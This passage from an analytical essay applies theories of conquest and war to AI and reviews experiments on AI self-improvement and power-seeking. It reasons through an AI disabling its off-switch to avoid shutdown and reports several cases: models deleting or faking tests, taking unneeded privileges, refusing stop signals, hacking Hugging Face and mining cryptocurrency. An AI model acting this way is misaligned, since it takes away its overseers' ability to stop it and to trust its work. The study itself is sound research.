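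Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that the cases show as much as Liberman thinks. Countries that resist fiercely are harder to occupy, so a sample of successful occupations contains too many countries that were easy to exploit. France fell quickly in 1940 and then gave the Germans little trouble, but Britain might have given them more. The only case after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, is also the weakest. One estimate put the costs of the whole Soviet empire as high as 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds going to Eastern Europe. A 1988 report to the Soviet premier put the annual subsidy to the region at $17 billion.

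Brooks accepts that a ruthless occupier may be able to suppress resistance. He argues that an economy based on knowledge would still yield less, for several reasons:

- Skilled people can flee, and machines are less useful without the workers trained to run them.
- Investors won't risk money on new ideas if a conqueror might confiscate the results.
- Close supervision discourages innovation, but an occupier needs more of it when the work is mental, because nobody can see whether an engineer is thinking or shirking.
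- Production is spread over many countries. A conqueror may capture a factory that makes transmissions and find that the engines and bodies come from elsewhere.

He thinks none of these is decisive alone, but that together they have greatly reduced the benefits of conquering the most advanced countries. He is deducing what would happen, while Liberman's evidence comes from actual occupations of older kinds of economy. Neither had an example of an occupied country whose wealth was mostly knowledge.

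The conqueror's own economy matters too. According to *Crude Calculations* (2021), existing theories can't explain why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth is easy to extract, such as oil, which doesn't flee or need close supervision. The paper's explanation starts with the conqueror's productivity, which has opposing effects on the profit from conquest. One is to raise the opportunity cost, because a country that sends its workers to occupy an oil field loses what they would have made at home. For the same reason, the AI in the contest fought less after its production improved.

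Both explanations assume a human conqueror and might apply much less to an AI. Brooks's conqueror needs the knowledge in other people's heads. An AI that could do the scientists' work itself wouldn't need them to stay. If it still used their work, it could judge much better than a human official whether they were shirking. For such an AI, the valuable parts of a knowledge economy would be its land, power stations and computers, which can't flee. The conquered country would be more like the farmland of earlier centuries, though the AI wouldn't need people to work it.

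Domination might also divert fewer resources from other work. A country has a limited number of people, so each soldier is one fewer worker. An AI that can run more copies of itself would give up only the hardware and energy that the occupation uses. These could still be scarce, and the spread of production across many countries would also hamper an AI, at least until it could make chips and machines from start to finish. So the evidence from knowledge economies is most reassuring about an AI that still depends on human skills, and such an AI is also less able to conquer anyone.

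### Why rivals may not wait

An agent might expect to gain nothing from conquest and still end up in a fight. The political scientist James Fearon starts *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with a puzzle. War destroys things both sides value, so there should always be a settlement they both prefer. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100. The first has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. The first side can then expect 60 from war and the second 20, so any division that gives the first between 60 and 80 is better for both.

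One reason they may fail to agree is that each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to mislead. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan had better forces than the Russians believed. It couldn't convince them by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win might have given away its advantage. An AI might have the same difficulty. If it proved that it could break into a power grid, the operators would learn which flaw to repair.

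Better thinking could reduce this kind of conflict by helping each side estimate the other's strength. It helps less with the *commitment problem*, Fearon's other explanation, in which both sides know everything relevant but can't trust each other to keep an agreement later. The problem is especially serious when one side is growing stronger.

In his model, two states divide something each year. State A has a probability p₁ of winning a war this year and a higher probability p₂ from next year on. Each state values next year's payoff at δ times this year's. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over, and it can't bind itself in advance to ask for less. B therefore does better to attack now if

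δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where c is what war costs B, as a multiple of the yearly amount in dispute.

Suppose the amount is 100 a year and δ is 0.9, so that 100 a year forever is worth 1,000 today. A's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 80%, and war costs B 100. If B attacks now, it expects 70% of 1,000, minus 100, or 600. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. From next year A will demand 90, leaving B 10 a year, so waiting is worth at most 190. A's promise to be generous later won't help, because B knows that A will have no reason to keep it.

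The speed of the change makes war likely here. With the same figures, a jump from 30% to 35% in one year would be just enough to make B attack. But A could rise from 30% to 80% over eight years, in steps that start at about four points and gradually get larger, without ever making an attack worthwhile for B. A would have to compensate B each year by giving up most of what they were dividing. An AI that improved over a decade could compensate its rivals in this way, but it wouldn't have time to if it improved as much over a weekend.

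Fearon's example is the First World War. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it would break that promise once it was strong enough. Fearon claims only that this fear made Germany much readier to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

### An agent that wants nothing from anyone

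In Fearon's model, both states want what they are dividing. If the theorem prover wanted only to settle its conjecture, and everyone knew this, nobody would need to fear its growing strength. But people can't easily check what an AI wants, or whether it will want the same thing after its next improvement.

Suppose people share the world with an AI that will soon become much stronger. The figures are as before, except that people can now try to switch the AI off, which takes 10 from what they have and has a 95% chance of success. Trying this has an expected value of 940 to them. If they leave the AI on, they keep the full 1,000 if it is harmless and expect about 271 if it exploits its strength. They should therefore try to switch it off if they think there is more than about an 8% chance that it will exploit them. This leaves out any useful work the AI does for them, which would make them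 more willing to leave it on.

A harmless prover might foresee this. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that people will switch it off before it finishes, and only a 10% chance of getting caught if it disables the switch, it has a reason to disable the switch even though it wants nothing they own. If they noticed, they would have the evidence of danger they were looking for. Self-improvement can thus lead to conflict even when the agent wants nothing more than it did before, because others have more to fear from it.

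The danger is greatest when whoever moves first is likely to win. Fearon writes p_f for A's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s for its chance if it waits for B to attack. With war costs of c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are dividing, no peaceful division can last if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Suppose A and B must divide 100 units, and each would lose 10 by going to war. A would win 80% of the time if it attacked first and 40% if B did. A will then attack unless it gets at least 70 units, and B will attack unless it gets at least 50, which is more than the 100 available. Repeated dealings don't solve this problem, since the loser may not survive to retaliate.

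Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. European leaders in 1914 greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking first, yet they had been living at peace with the same weapons. More often, the advantage of striking first narrows the range of acceptable agreements, which makes other disputes more dangerous. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind wars to stop a rising rival, preemptive attacks, and conflicts over things that affect future strength, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938.

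But an AI and the people who can switch it off may be closer to the extreme case than two states are. A single successful action by either side could end the contest, and an attack on software might take very little effort. If an AI could survive a first strike, for example because it had copies elsewhere, it would have less reason to strike first. It would also be harder to stop, so people would have a stronger reason to act before it made the copies.

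A long view doesn't necessarily make agents more peaceful either. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a war can change the balance of power permanently, while a settlement has to be renegotiated and both sides must stay armed in the meantime. Suppose two equal rivals split 100 a year, and each spends 20 of its 50 on arms and keeps 30. War would destroy so much that each could expect only 5 this year, but the winner would then have the whole 100 every year and need no arms. With an even chance of winning, each expects 50 a year after the war. Peace is worth more over two years, at 60 against 55, but war is worth more over three, at 105 against 90. A patient agent with a limited goal can wait for better algorithms, but one that expects to share a world with armed rivals forever may decide to fight one war to end the rivalry.

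### How a rising agent could reassure others

A state that is growing stronger can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that when European powers gained territory, they were expected to let their rivals make similar gains, and sometimes did.

Algorithms are in one way much easier to share than territory, because the prover can strengthen its rivals by giving them its search method and still use the method itself. But rivals can't tell whether they have received its best method or its third-best, whereas they could see that a province had changed hands. The method may also be of little use to rivals with fewer computers, since many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. And if the discovery is better for attack than for defence, sharing it could make everyone less safe, just as more effective weapons left the owner in the earlier example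 with 10 instead of 75.

An agent could also improve only as fast as its rivals can accept, or let them inspect it. Salib suggested showing them its code, but this would make its promises credible only if the code revealed what the agent would do later, and nobody can yet read that from a trained network.

Peaceful dependence on others can be unstable too. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) question the idea that trade makes war unnecessary. They argue that war is more likely when a weaker state has a small sphere of influence and few institutions constrain the powerful state it has to deal with. An AI is in a similar position if it gets all its electricity and chips from people who could cut them off tomorrow. It might trade while the supply lasts but still want control of the power station in case its suppliers change their minds. Contracts or laws that bound the suppliers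 would weaken that motive, much as institutions do between states in Monteiro and Debs's account.

### Which improvements favour attack

The same discovery can serve production, defence and attack. The theorem prover could use a better search method to prove that a program has no security flaws of a certain kind, which helps whoever runs the program. But the search may instead turn up a counterexample, which is a way to break into the program. Whether the discovery favours attack or defence then depends on who searches first and how quickly people install repairs.

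An AI that learned to run on much less hardware would have less need to attack anyone, but people would find it harder to switch off. Better persuasion might help an AI reach agreements or get people to hand over things they would rather keep. A new way to design batteries would mostly help production, though armies use batteries too.

The clearest gains of 2025 and 2026 are in programming and AI research. For example, Anthropic's models sped up training code. In the contest model, these gains raise a₁. Programming skill also makes a system better at breaking into computers, so θ has probably risen too, but a test of training speed doesn't measure that increase. If a₁ and θ have risen together, an AI's share of a contest would stay about the same while the amount at stake grew.

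Much of the writing about AI and preventive conflict concerns the states that build AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that both, especially commitment problems, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state on the verge of superintelligence would soon be far stronger than its rivals and couldn't credibly promise not to use its advantage.

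The argument holds only if the rivals believe that superintelligence would shift power suddenly, that the leader would exploit it, and that an attack could prevent it. They might doubt that an attack could prevent it, since bombing a data centre destroys computers but not the knowledge of how to train a model on other computers. Evidence that AI progress will be gradual would also weaken their reason to attack, because the leader would have time to offer them something better. If they expected a sudden jump, they might attack even a developer that wanted only to cure diseases. A developer that expected such an attack might work in secret or build weapons first.

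## What present AI systems do when they can improve themselves or reach outward

Models of conflict and the history of conquest suggest what an agent would have reason to do. Researchers can also test AI systems directly by giving them the means to improve themselves or to acquire things. The results are easy to misread, because an AI's behaviour depends on what it can do, what it tends to do when given a choice, and what people have trained or told it to do. If a system breaks into a server on request, this shows that it can, but not that it would do so unasked. A system that leaves the server alone may have no use for it, may not know how to break in, or may have been trained not to.

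### When models stop changing themselves

A language model usually reads a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models from 2024 and 2025 write their own. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and adopted or discarded it. The model could continue for up to 20 versions or declare that it had nothing left to improve. Stroganov asked for a better version in some runs and a happier one in others, and in the rest left the model free to do anything or nothing. Each model did three runs under each of these three conditions, for a total of 54.

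The two Claude models stopped on their own in all 18 runs, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped.

To test whether the changes had any effect, Stroganov took runs in which the task was to become better and generated new answers with the prompts from before and after a change. The model judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was reversed.

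| Model | Runs in which it stopped | Drafts it discarded | Changes judged better / worse / no different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Across the five models tested, a self-written prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. GPT-4o mostly swapped one adjective for another and described the results as great advances. GPT-5.1's prompts tripled in length, and its answers tended to get worse. Even the Claude models gained mainly from their first prompt. Of their six later changes, two helped, two hurt and two made no difference. None of the models considered that a difference between two answers might be due to chance.

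The Claude models typically said they had stopped because testing turned up no faults worth fixing, not because of the fear of a successor that Salib predicted. The instructions also allowed every model to stop. A new prompt doesn't change the underlying model, so the models had less to fear than if they had been retraining themselves.

The runs about happiness slightly resemble the case of an agent that can satisfy itself directly. In one, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt to eight words about truth, curiosity and thinking together, and stopped. GPT-5.1 kept adding permissions to feel content, until one prompt was 2,813 words long. On average, 31% of the happiness prompts mentioned a user, compared with 99% when the task was to become better. But no model could set its own reward, and a prompt that describes contentment is not evidence that the model felt any.

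Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts that models wrote when they were free to do anything, and found no language of domination, deception or power-seeking. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in every model's prompts. However, the models could only edit prompts and hold conversations, so they had no opportunity to dominate anything. Their developers had already trained them as helpful assistants, and the values they wrote down resembled those they stated when they had not modified themselves. With only three runs per combination, the differences between models are only suggestive. Stroganov also acknowledges that Claude helped to write the paper, which may have biased it.

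### Gains that are only noise

Chance can easily look like self-improvement, as Xu, Yan and colleagues show in *Phantom Gains* (2026). They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from a mathematics competition. It never solved 25 of them. When they tested it again without training it, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once. If someone had trained the model between the two tests, they could have reported that it had learned to solve 28% of the problems it had failed to solve before.

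If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts in the first test and about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the second. About a fifth of such problems would therefore look newly learned even if the model had not improved.

Xu and colleagues then compared several kinds of training using a stricter test, based on 1,408 attempts at each problem by the untrained model. In self-training, the model learns from a selection of its own answers, such as the correct ones. Three forms of self-training improved results on at most 2 of the 22 problems that the model had rarely or never solved, while training on answers from a much larger model improved results on 8 to 11. Self-training also made the model worse on some problems. Of 1,163 problems of borderline difficulty, 88 to 106 went from usually solved to usually unsolved,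 compared with 8 without any training.

Learning from a larger model is inward improvement, but it requires access to that model. An AI that had learned all it could from its own answers would have a reason to seek that access, whether by asking, paying or stealing. However, the experiment covers only one small model and three rounds of light training, so a stronger model might learn more from its own work. The comparison between the two kinds of training was inconclusive on the ten problems that Qwen3-8B had never solved.

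### When models rewrite the software around them

A *harness* is the software that surrounds a model and controls what information it receives and retains, which tools it can use and how often it runs. A better harness is inward improvement if the model gets more done on the same hardware.

Organising a model's work differently can greatly improve its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and aims the player has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the standard harness and at 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the information available to it as it plays. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. But people made this improvement, not the model, and the scores don't measure how much computation each harness used.

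In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested whether models could build their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 almost from scratch. They tried nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, three times each. Each of the 27 harnesses went through two rounds in which it played five practice games, and the model then studied the results and could revise the code. They also scored every version on 20 other games that gave the model no feedback.

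On those 20 games, the first versions averaged 24.5 out of 100, with a range from 0 to 97. Two revisions raised the average by 8.4 points on the practice games but by only 2.8 on the others. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may have had no effect on average. Fifteen harnesses improved and twelve got worse. In one revision, GPT-5.6 Sol managed its memory and moves better and raised its score from 29 to 54 at almost the same cost per game. In another case, it cut its costs from $31 to $7 a game over two revisions, and its score fell from 44 to 22.

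The models could have kept a harness as it was, but they changed at least 84 lines of code all 54 times. If they had gone back to whichever version did best on the practice games, the average gain would have been 4.5 points and only five harnesses would have got worse. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs an independent test. Much better harnesses were possible. One developed under human guidance scored 100 on every game with Claude Opus 5, while those that Opus 5 built for itself at the same effort setting averaged 40 after two revisions.

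A system that tries many changes and discards most of them has had more success. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one agent proposes changes to another agent's code. The system tries each new version on a set of AI research tasks and keeps it only if it beats the best version so far on hidden tests. Over eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent the company's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

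Every version had the same budget for each task, so the gains came from better methods. The final version also matched or beat the staff's agent on four sets of tasks that weren't used to select it, including one on weather forecasting that was unlike any of the selection tasks. Like Anthropic's gains in speeding up training code, these gains were on tasks that a computer could score.

The improved agent was also less likely to *reward hack*, which means raising its visible score without doing the intended task better. On a separate set of programming tasks, its rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the staff's agent. An agent can therefore improve without becoming more inclined to exploit its scorer, though the hidden tests may have helped by making it less useful to exploit visible scores.

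Srikanth and colleagues work for Weco AI, which makes the agent, so independent replication would be valuable. The process was also less self-contained than its name suggests, because the staff's own agent proposed the changes, and it ran on a stronger model than the agents it was rewriting. When the researchers gave an improved agent this job, it found further improvements, but they couldn't tell whether it did the job any better. The fixed budget applied to each test, not to the whole search, which took eight days of testing. An agent on fixed hardware would have had to give up that much other work to find the same improvements.

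People also wrote the rule that made AIDE² discard 92 of its 99 rewrites. The models that built ARC-AGI-3 harnesses had no such rule and discarded nothing, though they could often have used their practice scores to see when to return to an earlier version. An agent can't rely on self-improvement in place of outside resources unless it can tell its improvements from its mistakes, and most of the models in these experiments needed people's help to do that.

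### How a few lines of instruction change the result

What looks like an agent's own way of improving may come partly from its instructions. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improve a program for one of six tasks, such as packing circles into a square or playing the number game 2048. Each run had 15 sessions of up to half an hour. The only thing that varied between runs of the same task was a short statement of values in the agent's instructions. These came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values:

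- openness to change;
- conservation, which favours caution and continuity;
- self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power;
- self-transcendence, or concern for others and the wider world.

Other runs had no values, or an irrelevant text of similar length. There were ten runs of each kind for every task.

Agents with the openness statement did best. Across the tasks, the chance that such a run outscored one without values was 38 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. On the same measure, agents with the conservation statement were at a disadvantage of 27 points, and those with the self-transcendence statement were at a disadvantage of 16. Instructions to value achievement and power (self-enhancement) made no clear difference to how well agents improved their programs. These agents had no opportunity to pursue power in any other way, because their rules confined them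 to their own workspaces.

The statements also affected what the agents built, with openness leading to longer and more complex programs. Scores correlated more closely with a program's size and complexity than with the money or time the agent spent, which suggests but does not show that the choice of method mattered more than the amount of computing. When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own values on one task, the differences between groups shrank to about a third. The effect also depends on the model, since openness had no advantage over conservation with Claude Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model.

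These agents improved themselves because people told them to. Their behaviour shows how well they can do it and how the wording of a task affects them, but not whether they would choose self-improvement over other ways to reach a goal.

### Power-seeking that nobody asked for

Experiments on external power have a different limitation, because they usually give models no way to improve themselves. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models administered a simulated computer system, doing tasks such as configuring a server. A model could complete each task with modest access and resources, but could also take more than it needed. In some runs, the model was told that it would be terminated if it failed too many tests, that reviewers would look for shortcuts, or both.

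An AI judge looked for signs of power-seeking in 2,800 tasks and flagged 51, or 1.82%. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those, leaving 40, or 1.43%. After a statistical correction for the judge's errors, the estimates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unnecessary changes to the system were the most common type of power-seeking, and the average score for acquiring resources was 0.87%. The threat of termination alone didn't make power-seeking more common, as the judge flagged 1% of tasks with the threat and 2% without it.

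Some of these figures reflect ability more than motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks and sometimes began them before anyone asked, guessing what they required. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to confusion rather than strategy. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, which gave it fewer opportunities to misbehave than a more persistent model would have.

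Power-seeking was also more common in longer tasks. The judge flagged 1% of tasks finished within five turns and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. This is roughly consistent with models seeking extra control when they run out of ideas. But longer tasks also give a model more time to get confused, and the pattern was significant within only two of the seven models.

Azarm and colleagues checked that the judge could recognise power-seeking by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. The model could therefore do these things when told to, but it rarely did them otherwise. This control used only one model, which was also the judge, and its instructions were too explicit to show how well the judge detects subtler cases.

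The 1.82% figure also depends on what was counted. The judge ignored unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice. The human reviewers read only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed and assumed the rest were harmless. Azarm and colleagues counted refusals to stop separately. When security alerts with the correct code told Claude Opus 4.6 to abandon its task, it refused 60% to 70% of them because it suspected someone had stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and demanded better proof. A careful human administrator might be suspicious too, but people need a reliable way to stop an AI even when it suspects a trick.

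The low rate fits several explanations. The tasks were limited, so extra power was of little use once a model had finished. Developers had also trained the models to follow instructions. Finally, ten short tasks gave the models little time to benefit from anything they acquired. If the models held back because the tasks were limited, they might stop doing so when given an open-ended goal, but training might restrain them even then.

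### Going outside for information

Some of the models in *SysAdmin* interfered with the tests of their work. GPT-5.2 deleted the test script after failing for 15 turns to configure a server. GPT-5 Mini couldn't build a database program, so it read the test and made a fake program that gave the expected answers. Azarm and colleagues classed this as *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose, and didn't count it as power-seeking. But an agent that deletes its test, much like the agent that held a card in front of the camera, has gained control over something outside itself instead of getting better at the work.

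A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They acted on the outside world to gain knowledge, as Omohundro had expected AI systems to do. Because the agents had been assigned to hack, the incident is weak evidence of how often agents with other tasks would do the same. But it shows that an agent can do harm in search of knowledge even if it isn't trying to keep control of the systems it breaks into.

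*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, describes a case closer to simple acquisition. During training, an agent called ROME used some of the available processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine, without being prompted to do either. The researchers regarded this as a side effect of training the agent by trial and error to use tools. The incident shows that training can lead an agent to use computing resources in ways nobody requested, but not that ROME had judged this more useful than improving its own methods.

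### A test with both routes open

None of these experiments lets an agent choose between improving itself and acquiring outside resources at a comparable price. Lehmann and Vahdati came closest, because their models could raise a score either by writing a better harness or by paying for more calls to the model that played the games. Their instructions were to aim mainly for a high score but use paid calls economically. After two revisions, nine harnesses scored higher and cost less to run, six scored higher but cost more, nine cost less but scored lower, and three were worse on both. But Lehmann and Vahdati didn't set prices that made the two methods equally worthwhile, and the extra calls didn't deprive anyone else of anything.

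A direct test could give a theorem prover ten computers and enough money for ten purchases. Each purchase would either add a computer or pay for work on the search method that increased its speed by a tenth of the original. If output is speed multiplied by the number of computers, ten purchases of one kind would double output, while five of each would multiply it by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A prover that wanted as many proofs as possible should therefore buy five computers and spend the rest on its search method.

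The experimenters would then give half of the provers, chosen at random, a search method that was twice as fast. Provers whose goal was to produce as many proofs as possible should then spend all their money on computers, buying twice as many as they would have without the faster method and quadrupling their original output. A prover that needed only to double its output, and could keep any money it didn't spend, should buy nothing if it received the faster method. Otherwise, it should make nine purchases, at least two of them computers. If it still bought computers after receiving the faster method, it would be seeking external power beyond what its stated goal required.

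To test for domination, the experimenters could add computers that other users needed. The prover could rent idle machines, or take busy ones for free by stopping the users' jobs, with a known chance that someone would notice and end the run. The users could be simulated so that nobody was harmed. The experimenters could then improve the prover's search method, its ability to avoid detection, or both, and see whether it took machines more or less often. This would show whether greater ability reduced the risk of taking machines faster than it reduced the benefit.

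The experimenters would first have to confirm that the prover could use each method by making it use each one separately. They would then give it neutral instructions to see what it tended to do, and run it again with taking machines forbidden or allowed to see how much its behavior depended on what people told it. To measure the effect of training the model to be a helpful assistant, they would need a version from before that training. That version might also be less capable, so they would have to compare the two at similar levels of skill.

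Some provers should receive a fake improvement that changes nothing, for the same reason that Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice. A model might also behave better if it recognised the experiment as a test, so the experimenters would need to vary how obvious the test was. These controls would take many runs. Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment scored most versions only once and still used at least $18,000 of computing. They estimate that evaluating every version ten times would have cost about $145,000. Simpler tasks would make each run cheaper, as long as they left the prover something worth improving.
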